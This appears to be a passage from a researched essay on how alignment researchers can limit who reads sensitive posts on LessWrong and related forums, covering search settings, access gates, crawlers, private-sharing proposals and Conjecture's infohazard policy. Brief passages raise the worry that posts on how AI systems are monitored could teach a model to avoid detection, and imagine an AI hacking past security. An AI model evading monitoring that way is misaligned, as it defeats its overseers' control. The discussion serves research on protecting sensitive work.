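Noindex is a setting that asks search engines not to list a page. The EA Forum's administrators can apply it to a user's profile and to individual posts if the author asks, though for a time they did not advertise this. A user's comments remain searchable because they appear on other people's posts. Anyone can still read a noindexed post by browsing the forum or following a link. The post loses readers who would have found it by searching for the subject, including researchers who do not know that the forum exists.

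Noindex is easy to confuse with robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages not to fetch. As *Keeping content out of LLM training datasets* points out, Google may list a page it has never read if other sites link to it. Using both on the same page can therefore backfire, because a search engine that obeys robots.txt never opens the page and so never finds the noindex setting.

Anyone with the address can read an unlisted post, but the site does not show it in any list. Leake published some of her riskier writing this way and sent the links to a few people she trusted. This keeps out strangers who have never heard of the post better than a login gate does, because registering an account does not help them find it. But if someone forwards the link, anyone who receives it can read the post without an account, and the author may never find out.

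EA Forum authors can also keep a post off the front page by unticking a box. The post still appears in the list of all posts, in recent discussion and on the author's profile, so unticking the box does little except reduce how many people notice it.

### How copies leave a forum

A gate controls only the forum's own copy of a post, and public posts are usually copied elsewhere before long. GreaterWrong, an independent site, displays LessWrong's posts and comments in a different layout. The Internet Archive and some private individuals also keep copies of the public site. When EA Forum users asked for better ways to delete or hide their old writing, one commenter replied that a short program on an office computer could download much of the forum's content in under five minutes.

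These services normally get the same page as a logged-out visitor, so they should receive nothing if the server restricts a post from the moment it goes live. If the researcher publishes openly and asks for a login gate that evening, the copies made that afternoon will survive, so she has to choose the restriction before she publishes.

The operator has to find every route by which the software sends posts out. EA Forum users can ask to be notified when a particular author publishes, and can follow posts through a feed, a stream of new items that other programs read automatically. An email stays in the recipient's inbox even if the author later withdraws the post. A title alone can reveal too much. If the researcher called her post "Putting the hardest examples last saves a third of training compute", a gate on the body would protect only the details.

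Posting to both LessWrong and the EA Forum at once creates another gap. The software copies the author's later edits from one forum to the other, but an operator would have to make sure that the restriction is copied too. Otherwise a reader blocked on LessWrong could open the same text on the EA Forum.

Some posts are copied automatically, without anyone deciding to copy that particular post. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that uses text-to-speech software to read posts from these communities, turned Leake's call to stop publishing ideas about AI into an episode. Her text also appeared at a separate EA Forum address labelled for bots. This did no harm because she had written the piece for the public and it contained no technical secret. The same process could just as easily have sent a post describing a training trick to podcast apps.

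Once a reader has passed a post's gate, the software can do little to stop them from sharing its contents. They can take a screenshot, describe the idea to a colleague, or paste the post into an AI assistant. On the EA Forum, the standard licence may also let them republish it. An author who wants different terms can host the text on another site and post only a link, as the forum suggests, which would also let her use any access controls that site offers.

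### Crawlers that collect training data

Some authors worry more about AI models learning from their posts than about people reading them. One LessWrong user asked the site to let authors opt out of having their posts used for training, because many posts describe how people monitor AI systems and how a system might avoid detection. The user thought a model trained on this material would be harder to catch if it turned against its developers. This is a different concern from helping companies build stronger systems, but both involve the same crawlers.

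The forums have generally let these crawlers in. At the time of *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training*, none of the three forums had a robots.txt file that barred programs that collect text for language models. In *Cam's Shortform*, Cam complained that LessWrong was blocking Anthropic's model Claude. Replies that appear to come from the LessWrong team explained that the block was an accident. An aggressive bot had overloaded the site the night before, and a temporary firewall had also blocked Claude. LessWrong's robots.txt did exclude the separate web addresses of individual comments, which had confused crawlers by showing them the same text many times, but crawlers could still read those comments on each post's main page.

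Many crawlers would probably have obeyed if the forums had used robots.txt to ask them to stay away. When computer scientists tested this on their own websites, most large AI companies' crawlers respected the file, while some other crawlers, including ByteDance's, ignored it. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, investigated complaints that the AI search company Perplexity was still obtaining pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawlers, and concluded that Perplexity was using undeclared ones. A site can also block a crawler by the name it gives when it requests a page, but the site's operator must know the name, and a crawler can give a false one.

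If one crawler collects a post against its author's wishes, many developers may end up with it, because developers share data. Common Crawl is a large public collection of web pages, and Meta trained its first LLaMA model partly on data derived from it. Any developer can download a post that enters such a collection, including developers whose own crawlers would have skipped it at the author's request.

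Tests that try to tell people from programs are harder for scrapers to ignore, but scrapers can still beat them without much difficulty. *We built a tool to protect your dataset from simple scrapers* warns that commercial services can get a program past Cloudflare's test for a tiny fraction of a cent per attempt. Another tool, Anubis, makes each visitor's browser do a small calculation before showing a page, which is a nuisance for anyone who wants millions of pages. At least one group of scrapers responded by running real browsers to do the calculations.

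Authors can also put a "canary" in the text, a unique string of characters that developers are supposed to use to filter documents out of training data. Unlike the other methods, the canary stays with the text when someone copies it to another site. But it works only if developers cooperate, and they have done so inconsistently. Claude and an early version of GPT-4 could reproduce the canary from a well-known set of AI tests, so their training data probably included documents that contained it.

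A commenter under *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training* wrote that a filter that sometimes fails is acceptable if an author merely prefers that models not learn from a post. If the author needs to keep the post from models, the measure must be one that would also keep people out, though the commenter thought a login gate might be good enough in practice. A login gate might keep the post out of training data, but it would not stop an AI assistant from reading the text if a logged-in user provided it.

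The user who wanted the opt-out warned that people should use it only for posts they would have published anyway. Another commenter feared that people would share more because they felt protected. That possibility is awkward for anyone who supports gates as a way to help people speak more freely, because both the benefit and the danger come from authors posting what they would otherwise have withheld.

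### Staff at AI companies

The readers who could do most with the researcher's trick work at companies that train large models, and many of them already have accounts. People who care about AI safety have been taking jobs at these companies for years, and some wrote on the forums first. Paul Christiano first posted about the approach behind RLHF two years before he began working on it at OpenAI. Someone with that history would easily pass account-age and karma gates, and would have a good chance of passing one that required Alignment Forum membership.

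Many such people are also among the readers an alignment researcher most wants, because they know how large models behave in practice and can tell her whether her honesty result is likely to hold up. Some would keep the training trick to themselves if she asked. Others may feel obliged to tell their employer about something that could save it millions, or may mention it to a colleague on another team. A general rule applies to all of them equally, because the forum does not record where its users work or what they have promised to whom.

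The gates would do more to stop a company's other employees, such as an engineer who has never used LessWrong and finds the post through a search. Stopping them matters if the idea is obscure and no forum reader would pass it on, but makes very little difference if one colleague with an old account can post the main point in the company's internal chat.

### Break-ins and governments

A reader who doesn't meet a gate's conditions can try to break into the forum's database to get the text. Nobody would bother for a post that required only a login. The stricter the gate, the more a reader gains by breaking in rather than meeting its conditions, and the more the author depends on the site's security.

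In Leake's earlier thread, a commenter argued that a government would get a copy of anything on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum if it wanted to. Someone who wrote as "we", apparently a member of the LessWrong team, agreed that the site could not withstand a state, or even a "determined individual".

*Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* asks users not to rely on the site surviving a wave of large-scale cyberattacks when they keep highly sensitive information in drafts or private messages. It considers LessWrong an unattractive target for criminals, who would most likely search a stolen database automatically for passwords and other credentials. This is mildly reassuring for the researcher, since such a search would probably miss her training trick. But it also mentions that someone with a grudge could attack the site, and that person might read what they stole.

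Old copies of the database add to the risk. A person who seems to be on the LessWrong team was sure that some backups were still in cloud storage or on an old laptop. If these backups include private content, deleting a restricted post from the live site would not remove every copy. Staff may also have legitimate access. For example, the EA Forum's team can find private conversations in its database, although it does not go looking for them.

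Commenters in Leake's thread discussed how to keep secrets from a government. One recommended writing on a computer that physically could not connect to the internet, distributing the work only on paper, and discussing it only where there were no microphones, but doubted that LessWrong users had secrets worth that trouble. Another suggested that people could discuss ideas openly in code words. Someone dismissed this idea, saying that language models are good at undoing such disguises and that the forum has so few posts that an intelligence agency could have people read them all.

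One commenter objected that if a gate keeps out ordinary readers but not the intelligence services of the United States, Russia and China, the idea reaches only the most capable and dangerous outsiders. That would be a serious objection to restricting a weapon design. It is less persuasive for an idea that modestly reduces training costs, because the author is mainly concerned about the many companies that might read an open post, and no government is likely to break into a forum to get it.

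### Which readers each gate stops

The table covers the case where the server enforces each gate from the moment of publication and nobody who gets through passes on a copy. "Company staff" means people at AI companies who already have old accounts with high karma.

| Measure | What a new reader must do | Casual visitors | Search engines | Training-data crawlers | Company staff | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
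| Login | Create an account | Stops many | Stops | Stops most general crawlers, but not one with an account | Does not stop | Does not stop |
| Minimum account age | Create an account and wait | Stops nearly all | Stops | As for login, after a wait | Does not stop | Does not stop |
| Minimum karma | Write things that users vote up | Stops nearly all | Stops | Stops nearly all | Does not stop | Does not stop |
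| Alignment Forum membership | Produce alignment research that the forum accepts | Stops | Stops | Stops nearly all | Stops only non-members | Does not stop |
| Noindex | Arrive without using a search engine | Stops only those who would have searched | Stops listing by those that comply | Little or no effect | Does not stop | Does not stop |
| Unlisted link | Obtain the address | Stops those without the address | Usually stops, until someone posts the address publicly | Usually stops, until someone posts the address publicly | Stops those without the address | Does not stop |

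## Sharing research privately with chosen readers

The researcher can often tell the statistician who has studied training order for years from an engineer who wants to use the trick for a bigger model, but no general rule can. If she picks her own readers, she can include the statistician, who has no account and no karma, and leave out a forum regular whose employer worries her. Forum users have suggested ways to share privately, from sending an email to building a platform with its own staff and contracts.

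### Messages and shared documents

The simplest method is to send someone the draft. In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (September 2022), the LessWrong user porby wrote that, as they understood it, researchers already did this to some degree by sharing Google Docs through informal networks. This works well for an author with trusted colleagues, but such networks are hard to enlarge safely.

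An author without colleagues may not know whom to tell. porby imagined an independent researcher who finds a trick that makes models learn so fast that a small one trained on a workstation predicts text better than one of OpenAI's commercial models. The trick might also help with safety, so somebody ought to hear about it, but telling the wrong person could bring powerful AI much closer.

A newcomer who was a few days into alignment research replied with a milder version of the same problem. The newcomer wanted feedback to avoid useless directions, and was keeping a log in a Slack channel that a mentor could look at whenever convenient. But the log would contain potentially harmful ideas, and the newcomer didn't know whom to let in. porby suggested joining a training programme to meet people, and writing politely to researchers, who could decide whether to answer. Another option was to drop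 any questionable idea that wasn't well known, as porby had done a few times. porby also considered a register of people willing to answer occasional questions, a smaller commitment than mentoring.

A shared Google Doc can reveal deleted text because Google Docs keeps earlier versions. In 2022 the AI company Conjecture warned its staff about this in its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. The policy told them to give outsiders view-only access, which hides the history, and to share documents with named readers instead of anyone with the link.

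LessWrong's 2026 editor also gives each post a link that lets others comment on it or edit it. LessWrong described the link as a way to let an AI agent work on the post. An author who pastes the link into a commercial AI tool sends her draft to the company that runs the tool, which may be a company she hoped to keep it from.

### Choosing readers for each post

In 2022 Leake wanted LessWrong, or some other site, to let her choose which people or groups could read each post, perhaps with a small warning sign beside the title. Very few people were both trustworthy enough to read her work and close enough to her that she could message them a link whenever she finished a post. She would have trusted Yudkowsky with anything she wrote, for example, but felt she couldn't message him that often.

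A single list of trusted users would not have been enough for Leake, because she trusted some people with certain posts but not others. An author whose posts are fit for a group of experts also shouldn't automatically get to read everything those experts can read. To save effort, Leake suggested that an author could admit a whole organisation, such as MIRI, or use a standard list of trusted people. Someone would have to maintain that list, and one commenter worried about its social effects. If the researcher admits everyone at MIRI and one of them later joins a company that trains large models, the software can remove that person's access, but they will still know the trick.

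Leake later added "locked posts" to her own website for writing related to capabilities, encrypted so that she controls who can read them. An EA Forum user cited this as an example and suggested that the Alignment Forum add a feature like Twitter Circle, which let people show a tweet only to users they had picked. The user hoped that sharing posts this way would give alignment researchers an advantage, since they tend to cooperate while companies building AGI keep their best work from one another. The user also feared that a chosen reader might secretly pass the posts to a company, which would reduce that advantage.

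Another user, replying to Leake's 2022 request, wanted LessWrong to let anyone start a research group and post privately to it. The founder would choose the members once instead of listing readers for each post, which would suit a small team working on one project. In 2024, Chan similarly recommended that researchers form lasting, high-trust groups, share work inside them, and consider the side effects before releasing it more widely, perhaps in stages. He said that many people in alignment organisations already worked this way. For them, a LessWrong feature would mostly add convenience. Researchers who didn't belong to a group would still have to find one that would accept them.

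### Leventov's shared space

By January 2023, MIRI and the large AI companies were publishing less. Roman Leventov, who wrote about AI safety on LessWrong and the EA Forum, feared that independent safety researchers could no longer do useful work because they couldn't see what others had found. He proposed that a safety lab, or several together, open a private workspace to outsiders who signed a confidentiality agreement, accepted limits on publishing, and agreed to something like a non-compete clause. The outsiders would receive no salary and report to nobody, and the lab would pay only for the legal work and the computer systems.

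Everyone in the space would see the same material, much as a company's staff share documents and a chat system. They could also discuss mildly hazardous subjects there, such as the merits of different approaches to building AGI.

Leventov doubted parts of his own plan. Academics need to publish, so most recruits would be independent researchers, and he suspected some people worked independently because they were less able or less committed. Their work might not be worth the added risk of a leak. He thought a group of labs could overcome the shortage of recruits and would also spread good habits for handling secrets.

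### porby's hub

Leventov was simplifying porby's 2022 proposal for a hub where anyone could submit work but readers would need explicit approval. Submissions could be anything from a question to a full paper with data and code, and submitters could set a minimum level of access for each one. Only a handful of people would see the most sensitive material.

Most contributors couldn't search the hub, so people with access would have to read submissions and offer guidance. If the researcher submitted her training trick, for instance, one of these readers might know of a safety team that had tried it on larger models and found that the saving disappeared. The reader could tell her, or introduce her to the team if both sides agreed. Someone planning a project on an obscure published method could also find out whether others had tried it without drawing attention to the method by asking in public.

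porby also hoped to help employees of large AI companies. One of them might have a finding that matters for alignment, but the company won't pursue it because it doesn't improve a product, and won't publish it because it might reveal plans for one. Companies would want contracts that bound every reader to secrecy, and permissions that kept out their competitors' staff. The contracts could cause trouble of their own. A company might consider employees who had read the hub legally "tainted", since someone could later accuse it of using what they had learned there, and might therefore forbid them to join.

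The hub was meant for alignment work that touches on capabilities a little too much to publish comfortably, and porby didn't want it to become a "repository of doom". Ordinary security would be enough, since anyone who wanted such information could more easily hire a senior researcher from an AI company than kidnap someone with access to the hub.

A private outlet might encourage people to do riskier research. porby thought it would mostly encourage people who had been holding back out of caution, and that this could be good. Fear of helping capabilities might already be keeping researchers away from important problems, such as how models behave in situations unlike their training.

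porby then put the idea to about a dozen people in the field. They thought it might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them actually had, and none was enthusiastic about doing the coordination. porby also came to expect that staff at large organisations would submit nothing they wouldn't publish openly. The hub would then have to pay well-informed, highly trusted people to run it when they could have been doing research. porby still saw a gap, but concluded that the plan didn't fill it well.

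A dozen informal answers are weak evidence. The people porby asked already worked in the field and probably had colleagues to consult, so they may have needed a hub less than a newcomer would. But a hub also depends on people like them to read what newcomers send. One commenter suggested building it with GlobaLeaks, free software for receiving documents from whistleblowers. That might have saved some programming, but the hub would still have needed readers.

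Leventov thought porby had asked the wrong question, because the problem lay in how the whole field was organised and individuals might not notice it in their own work. He couldn't imagine his simpler workspace going unused. At least three people had been frustrated enough to write posts about the problem, and readers had agreed with them. This is some evidence that people want a place to share, but weaker evidence that they would respond to what others shared. His design relied less on such responses because members could search for themselves.

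porby agreed that the workspace looked much more practical and asked how it would choose members. It could rely on a grant-making fund's checks, on personal references, or on whether someone had written some good LessWrong posts. porby guessed that members could safely share only fairly mild material, but that this would still cover most of the capabilities ideas that alignment researchers come across.

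### Marked Posts

When Leake called for a stop to publishing in 2024, she said there was still no infrastructure for sharing such work privately. A commenter responded with a design called "Marked Posts". The name was deliberately dull, because words like "secret" or "private" would attract attention. The system would work as follows:

1. An existing member in good standing endorses a new one. The software records who endorsed whom, and alerts the administrators if a member, or the people who joined through that member, endorse too many others in a short time.
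2. Members see the title and abstract of each marked post in their feed. Nobody else sees the post.
3. A member who wants the full text clicks a button to declare that they are going to read it.
4. The software leaves a read receipt that the author, the administrators and the other members can see.
5. If a member opens an abnormally high number of marked posts, the software can stop them from opening more. It notifies the administrators and members who have read many of the same posts, who then talk to the person. If the person really is reading and understanding that much, they get a higher limit.

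The commenter expected these conversations to be pleasant. If the person wasn't leaking anything, members would be getting to know a newcomer who read a lot and liked to discuss theory. Receipts would also show members who else knew about a result, so they could discuss it with those people without worrying about revealing it.

The limit on reading is meant to stop someone from copying the whole collection. Another comment in the thread, apparently by the same person, argued that a private community large enough to compete with its adversaries will also attract their spies, while one divided into compartments small enough to stop the spies won't have enough lively discussion to solve alignment. The writer first concluded that nobody would ever build a suitable system, then softened the claim because tracking what everyone reads could stop a few spies from taking a large number of documents.

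It would help much less with the researcher's single trick. If 14 members opened her post and a company announced the same method six months later, she would have 14 names but no way to know whether any of them had leaked it or the company had found it independently. Her abstract would also have gone to every member without a receipt, so it would need to describe the result without revealing the ordering.

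One reader called the system fragile but worth trying. Another pointed out that a leaker could screenshot each post while reading it, and the software would record nothing unusual. The receipts might still discourage leaks, because members know their names are on a short list. The commenter who proposed Marked Posts had funding to develop the method for detecting suspicious endorsements and offered to speed up the work if the forum wanted it.

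### An encrypted forum

In the same thread, a user named Rogers proposed a copy of the Alignment Forum whose server couldn't read the posts. It would use public-key encryption, in which each person has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a matching private key that only they hold and that is needed to decrypt it.

An author would list the public keys of her chosen readers, and her computer would encrypt the post for each of them before sending it to the server. Each reader would download the encrypted text and decrypt it on their own machine. Someone who broke into the server or found an old backup would get posts they couldn't read. Rogers suggested requiring open-source browsers for extra security, and perhaps adding encryption that future quantum computers couldn't break.

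The main objection was that people lose their keys. One commenter said everyone they knew who had used encrypted chat on Element, a messaging program, had lost their keys, and with them their old conversations. A thief who stole a key could also read everything sent to its owner. The commenter wanted a reliable way to replace keys and recover accounts before building anything important on them. Rogers replied that Signal, another encrypted messenger, had worked well. The commenter answered that Signal doesn't try to carry old messages over to a new session, so users may not notice when they lose access. Losing access matters more on a forum, where people expect to find a post again after two years.

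Encryption would mainly protect the researcher from break-ins and curious administrators. It wouldn't stop a reader from taking a screenshot. If the forum supplied the decryption program, an attacker who controlled the site could also change the program to copy users' private keys.

In another LessWrong discussion, someone proposed using encryption to let authors deny having written a private post. Readers could still copy the post, but nobody could prove that a copy was genuine. This might help a person who fears embarrassment, but it wouldn't protect a training trick, because a company can test whether the trick works without knowing who wrote the post.

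Some people want private channels to keep research from AI systems as well as people. *Is Open Alignment Research Creating an Infohazard?* asked how researchers could work together without their public posts teaching misaligned AI to avoid detection. A commenter on porby's plan had wanted an encrypted library, or even one on paper, for the same reason. porby thought it worthwhile to keep such material out of training data where this was easy, but wouldn't make the hub much harder to use, since the extra security would matter only against an AI that could trick or hack its way past weaker security and exploit the research, yet somehow wasn't already extremely dangerous without it.

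### How Conjecture organised its secrets

Conjecture needed a way to share research privately among people who saw one another every day. Connor Leahy, who led the company, had earlier struggled to contain hazardous ideas at EleutherAI, an open research community. He said a good policy should make people share information deliberately, but should not make sharing as hard as possible.

The rules cover only information that could advance AI capabilities. The researcher's trick would qualify, since the policy's examples include techniques that train networks faster. Even when such a technique is already published, the policy forbids staff to reveal that Conjecture uses it or is interested in it. A company's interest can itself draw attention to a technique.

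Conjecture sorted its projects into three levels:

- **Secret:** only named individuals may know about the project, and they may be outside the company.
- **Private:** members of named groups may know, such as everyone at Conjecture and at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.
- **Public:** anyone may know. Conjecture counted LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum as public.

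Conjecture discouraged the middle level because people can easily disagree about who belongs to a group. Every secret or private project had an access document that listed who knew about it and what they could tell others. Conjecture admitted that the document was a small security risk, but considered it necessary for coordination.

A coordinator, originally Leahy, knows about every secret and private project. To add someone to a secret project, a member first speaks to the project's leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settles any dispute and can veto a newcomer even if everyone else accepts them.

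The policy makes it easier to make a project secret than to make it less secret. Any staff member may ask for a project to be made secret, and the coordinator should normally agree. A secret project can become private only if every member and the coordinator agree. Publishing a private project requires the agreement of every member and the approval of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior leader, loses their job, but the policy treats accidental leaks more gently so that people will report them.

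A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought these rules would be slow to follow, because outsiders often take months to do what someone expects to take days, and a busy coordinator could delay every project. The commenter suggested deadlines, such as two days to answer a secret project's request to add a collaborator. Without them, a team might put off consulting three useful people because getting permission was too much trouble. The commenter also thought at least two people should know all the secrets, because a chief executive can't plan well with no one to talk to. Another commenter noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, since each of them has to consent to the release.

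Conjecture recognised that secrecy would be hard on its staff, many of whom were young immigrants who socialised mostly with colleagues. People who feel stressed or isolated are also more likely to reveal a secret. The company therefore considered giving staff some non-secret work and letting them tell a trusted friend the outline of a project without its technical details. Telling another person usually makes a leak more likely, but it might reduce the risk if it makes the staff less lonely.

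### How the risk grows with each reader

Conjecture used a short calculation to explain why it didn't tell every employee everything. If each of *n* people independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, the probability that all of them keep it is *pⁿ*. Conjecture worked this out for 30 people. The table adds other group sizes and a higher value of *p*.

| Number of readers | Each keeps the secret with probability 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
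|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 30 | 97% | 74% | 21% | 4% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% | less than 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | less than 0.1% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

If the researcher names ten readers and each is 99 per cent reliable, there is about a 90 per cent chance that nobody leaks the trick. If she instead uses a karma gate that admits 1,000 people, the chance falls to about 37 per cent, even if each of them is 99.9 per cent reliable. Each would have to be about 99.99 per cent reliable to bring it back to 90 per cent. In practice, each of the 1,000 would probably be less reliable than the ten, because she chose the ten as people she trusts, while karma measures only whether people liked what someone wrote.

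The table assumes that readers act independently, but they influence one another and may all respond in the same way to a clear request for secrecy or a large offer from a company. In the extreme case, either everyone keeps the secret or everyone leaks it. If each reader is 99 per cent reliable, the chance of no leak is then 99 per cent for 1,000 readers as well as for ten. Real groups are somewhere in between, so at a given level of individual reliability the table probably overstates the danger of a large group. It also leaves out risks that no reader controls, such as a break-in at the site that stores the post.

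The risk of a leak also grows with time. Conjecture remarked that people find it easier to keep a secret for a month than for ten years. If each reader has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the trick secret for a single year, and one year has no effect on the next, ten readers have only about a 61 per cent chance of keeping it secret for five years. The author may not need that long if other groups are about to publish it.

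Nobody measured these probabilities, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing groups of different sizes. They also count every leak equally, whether a reader tells a spouse who soon forgets it or posts the code online.

### Private sharing in 2026

The policy was still on Conjecture's website in August 2026, but it isn't clear whether the company still follows it or how well it worked. The company had planned to review the rules every quarter. One commenter asked for a public update after six months, and noted that Conjecture might struggle to give one without revealing something it wanted to hide.

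There is no sign that anyone ran a shared platform like Leventov's workspace, porby's hub or Marked Posts in 2025 or 2026. Private sharing seems to have still relied on personal contacts and organisations' own systems. AI companies probably hold the largest private collections. Tan (2026), in *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, guessed that these companies have an "internal warehouse" of alignment findings they can never publish because the findings reveal too much about how they train their models. The employee porby imagined in 2022 faced a similar situation. If Tan is right, researchers inside such a company can discuss this work with many well-informed colleagues, while outside researchers may repeat it without knowing it exists.

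## The case against restricting access

Restricting access to a post can do harm even if nothing leaks. The researcher who wrote it may miss a comment that would have corrected her mistake, or another group may spend months repeating her experiment. People in AI safety have complained about such harms for years, mostly in response to Leake's call to stop publishing and MIRI's decision to keep its research private. Both went much further than a login gate, so some of the complaints apply only weakly to gates.

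### Whether secrecy spoils thinking

The first person to reply to Leake's 2024 post, probably the LessWrong user Zack_M_Davis, called her advice "undignified". The commenter agreed that some information is better kept quiet, but argued that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that the best people can't do their best thinking under "paranoid secrecy". The commenter had been studying the basics of deep learning and had written posts about them, believing that both writer and readers would make better decisions if they understood the technology. Another user replied that, with so little time left, those posts did more harm than good, and that the commenter should discuss such things only in private messages.

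Gao thought alignment researchers were already too scared to say things. He considered it even more harmful when they became too scared of coming up with something dangerous to think about capabilities. They then miss out on the best capabilities researchers' views on how to build AGI, which Gao found valuable even for people who disagree with them.

Open discussion also lets strangers correct errors. Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) explained MIRI's research plans. A LessWrong user named John_Maxwell commented under it that MIRI used the word "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. The user thought MIRI was confusing itself by mixing the two senses. Whether or not that was right, a stranger could raise the objection only because the plans were public.

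MIRI had argued for secrecy partly because its researchers reported thinking more freely in closed groups. In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Soares described closed rooms and retreats where everyone knew nothing would leave without a long and irritating approval process. Researchers there could discuss an idea with colleagues before deciding whether it was safe to publish, which they could not do in public. Soares expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall.

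Both sides believe that fear of speaking damages thought, but they disagree about what removes the fear. A gate frees an author to speak only if she trusts it. MIRI's researchers had good reason to trust a closed room, but a cautious author has little reason to trust a login gate that admits anyone with an email address, and she might hold back as much as she would on an open forum. The evidence for closed rooms is also limited to researchers' accounts of their own thinking, since MIRI published no measure of what they produced.

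### What happened at MIRI

In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called MIRI's step useful, if only because it would generate data on the consequences. The data were hard to interpret. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed, and he didn't mention secrecy as a possible cause. An outsider might have spotted a flawed theory sooner, but a public project could have failed too.

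Some evidence favours small closed groups. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in rural areas, and MIRI reported that they got faster feedback and changed direction more often. The biggest change was giving up on this research. The group therefore recognised without public criticism that the research had failed, though about three years after starting it.

People outside MIRI had different complaints. A forum user pointed out that for some research areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried, so others couldn't check its conclusions or avoid its mistakes. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, expected to be frustrated if it duplicated MIRI's private insights, though he still thought the policy might be beneficial.

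Soares doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. He compared such ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into a few equations. His argument is reasonable for ideas that eventually work. If an idea fails, nobody will condense it, but other researchers could still save time by hearing that it failed.

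Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before it announced its policy. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to tell an executive about their work, who could put people with similar projects in touch. People also discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a serious conversation about the question would make it arrive sooner. The rules made it hard to discuss the rules, and she argued that people who can't talk about the limits on their speech don't have freedom of speech.

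Taylor linked this environment to a severe mental health crisis she had in 2017. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in the comments that she had left out what he thought was the main cause, a circle of people hostile to MIRI. Readers seem to have found him persuasive. In her reply, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor noted that her first post had fallen from above 200 karma to 61, while his comment stood at 382. However, the rules she described could have harmed research whatever caused her crisis.

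Her account and Soares's are compatible, because colleagues can speak freely when outsiders are excluded but not when they are barred from asking each other questions. If both accounts are accurate, secrecy within a research group does more damage than secrecy toward outsiders. That counts against systems that set a separate readership for each post, because two people on the same project may not know what they are allowed to tell each other.

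### Newcomers who need to be seen

One commenter asked Leake how people could establish themselves as researchers if they published nothing. Prospective researchers also need public work to read. Donald Hobson, commenting on MIRI's policy, pointed out that many of the people who would make the important breakthroughs were probably not yet researchers. A young person who might join MIRI in five years would read its existing work to find out whether they suited the field, and would arrive having already thought along the right lines. Ben Pace called secrecy by default "a very bad strategy" for building a field, but thought it made sense for an organisation that only wanted to make research progress.

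MIRI agreed that sharing less work would have substantial drawbacks. It expected more trouble attracting and evaluating new researchers, because there would be fewer chances to try out collaborations, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. To make up for some of this, it ran four-and-a-half-day workshops and a summer programme, which had taken 30 fellows that year. These suited people who could travel and whom the organisers chose, but a public post can also reach a student whom nobody at MIRI has heard of.

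Leake admitted that alignment researchers would find it harder to succeed without communicating publicly, but thought this was still better than the present situation. That argument addresses the field as a whole, but not how an individual newcomer would get a job.

Publishing the harmless part of a project is more practical. Hobson wanted MIRI to post material only once it understood an area well enough to be confident that posting was safe, and he thought rough notes would be good enough. The hypothetical researcher could publish her finding about honesty and privately tell a possible employer that she has a second result. The employer would then have some evidence of her ability before agreeing to read the second result.

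Karma gates harm newcomers much more than login gates do. Someone thinking of hiring a newcomer can get past a login gate in less than a minute. A karma gate keeps newcomers from reading established researchers' restricted posts, and it hides newcomers' own work from people outside the forum who might have noticed it.

### Academics and policymakers

Another commenter thought that publishing had helped get academics on board with AI safety, and that their support had been important for policy. Biosecurity shows what can happen without publishing, because people in that field often have good reasons to keep threats private. An EA Forum user quoted a mentor who said that biosecurity advocates could not fully disclose why they recommended particular policies. Others became suspicious, and a backlash had begun. A broadly sympathetic professor couldn't understand how these people expected to solve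 a problem whose nature they couldn't discuss.

The user gave the example of stockpiling powered respirators. Buying them for one per cent of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each, and they last only about five years. A government would want to know what sort of pandemic could justify the expense. To answer, advocates would have to describe the threat in detail, which they are trying to avoid.

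Leake doubted that informing the public about AI was useful. She thought, though she wasn't sure, that people who learn how powerful AI is and decide to build it do more damage than people who become frightened can prevent. She argued that if fewer people know, a larger share of them will have worked it out by thinking hard, and those people are more likely to be cautious. But keeping the public uninformed leaves little room for regulation, since officials can hardly restrict a technology if nobody has explained to them why it is dangerous.

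A biosecurity grant-maker replied that hazards did make openness difficult, but that her organisation's lack of transparency also came from the time it takes to write things up, relationships with donors, and worries about public relations. She thought these would be easier to change. Officials could still struggle to learn from a forum without gates if its authors never explain their work to people outside the field.

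Policymakers may lose little when a single post is restricted. An official can understand that training is getting cheaper without knowing how the researcher ordered her examples. Academics, however, need the method to test it or build on it. They can register to read a post behind a login gate, but if they cite a post behind a karma gate, most of their readers won't be able to read it.

### The price of a mild restriction

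Research on the human genome gives some reason to doubt the argument that a login gate burdens people very little. Around 2001, the company Celera had sequenced some genes before the public Human Genome Project reached them. People could look at Celera's data, but Celera limited redistribution and charged for commercial use until the public project had sequenced the same genes, which it did by 2003. The economist Heidi Williams found that these genes led to roughly 20 to 30 per cent less later research and product development than genes that had always been in the public domain.

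Celera's terms were a much greater obstacle to a company than creating an account would be, so a login gate should have a smaller effect. But the study shows that partial restrictions on information can reduce how much people build on it, even when they can still see it. Whether that is bad depends on the result. The researcher would like others to build on her finding about honesty, but the reason to restrict the training trick is to prevent that.

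Gating one post makes little difference to someone who reads LessWrong without an account, so authors may also start doing it out of habit. If they gate half of the posts on a subject, that reader gets a distorted picture of it and may not realise that anything is missing.

### Who counts as trusted

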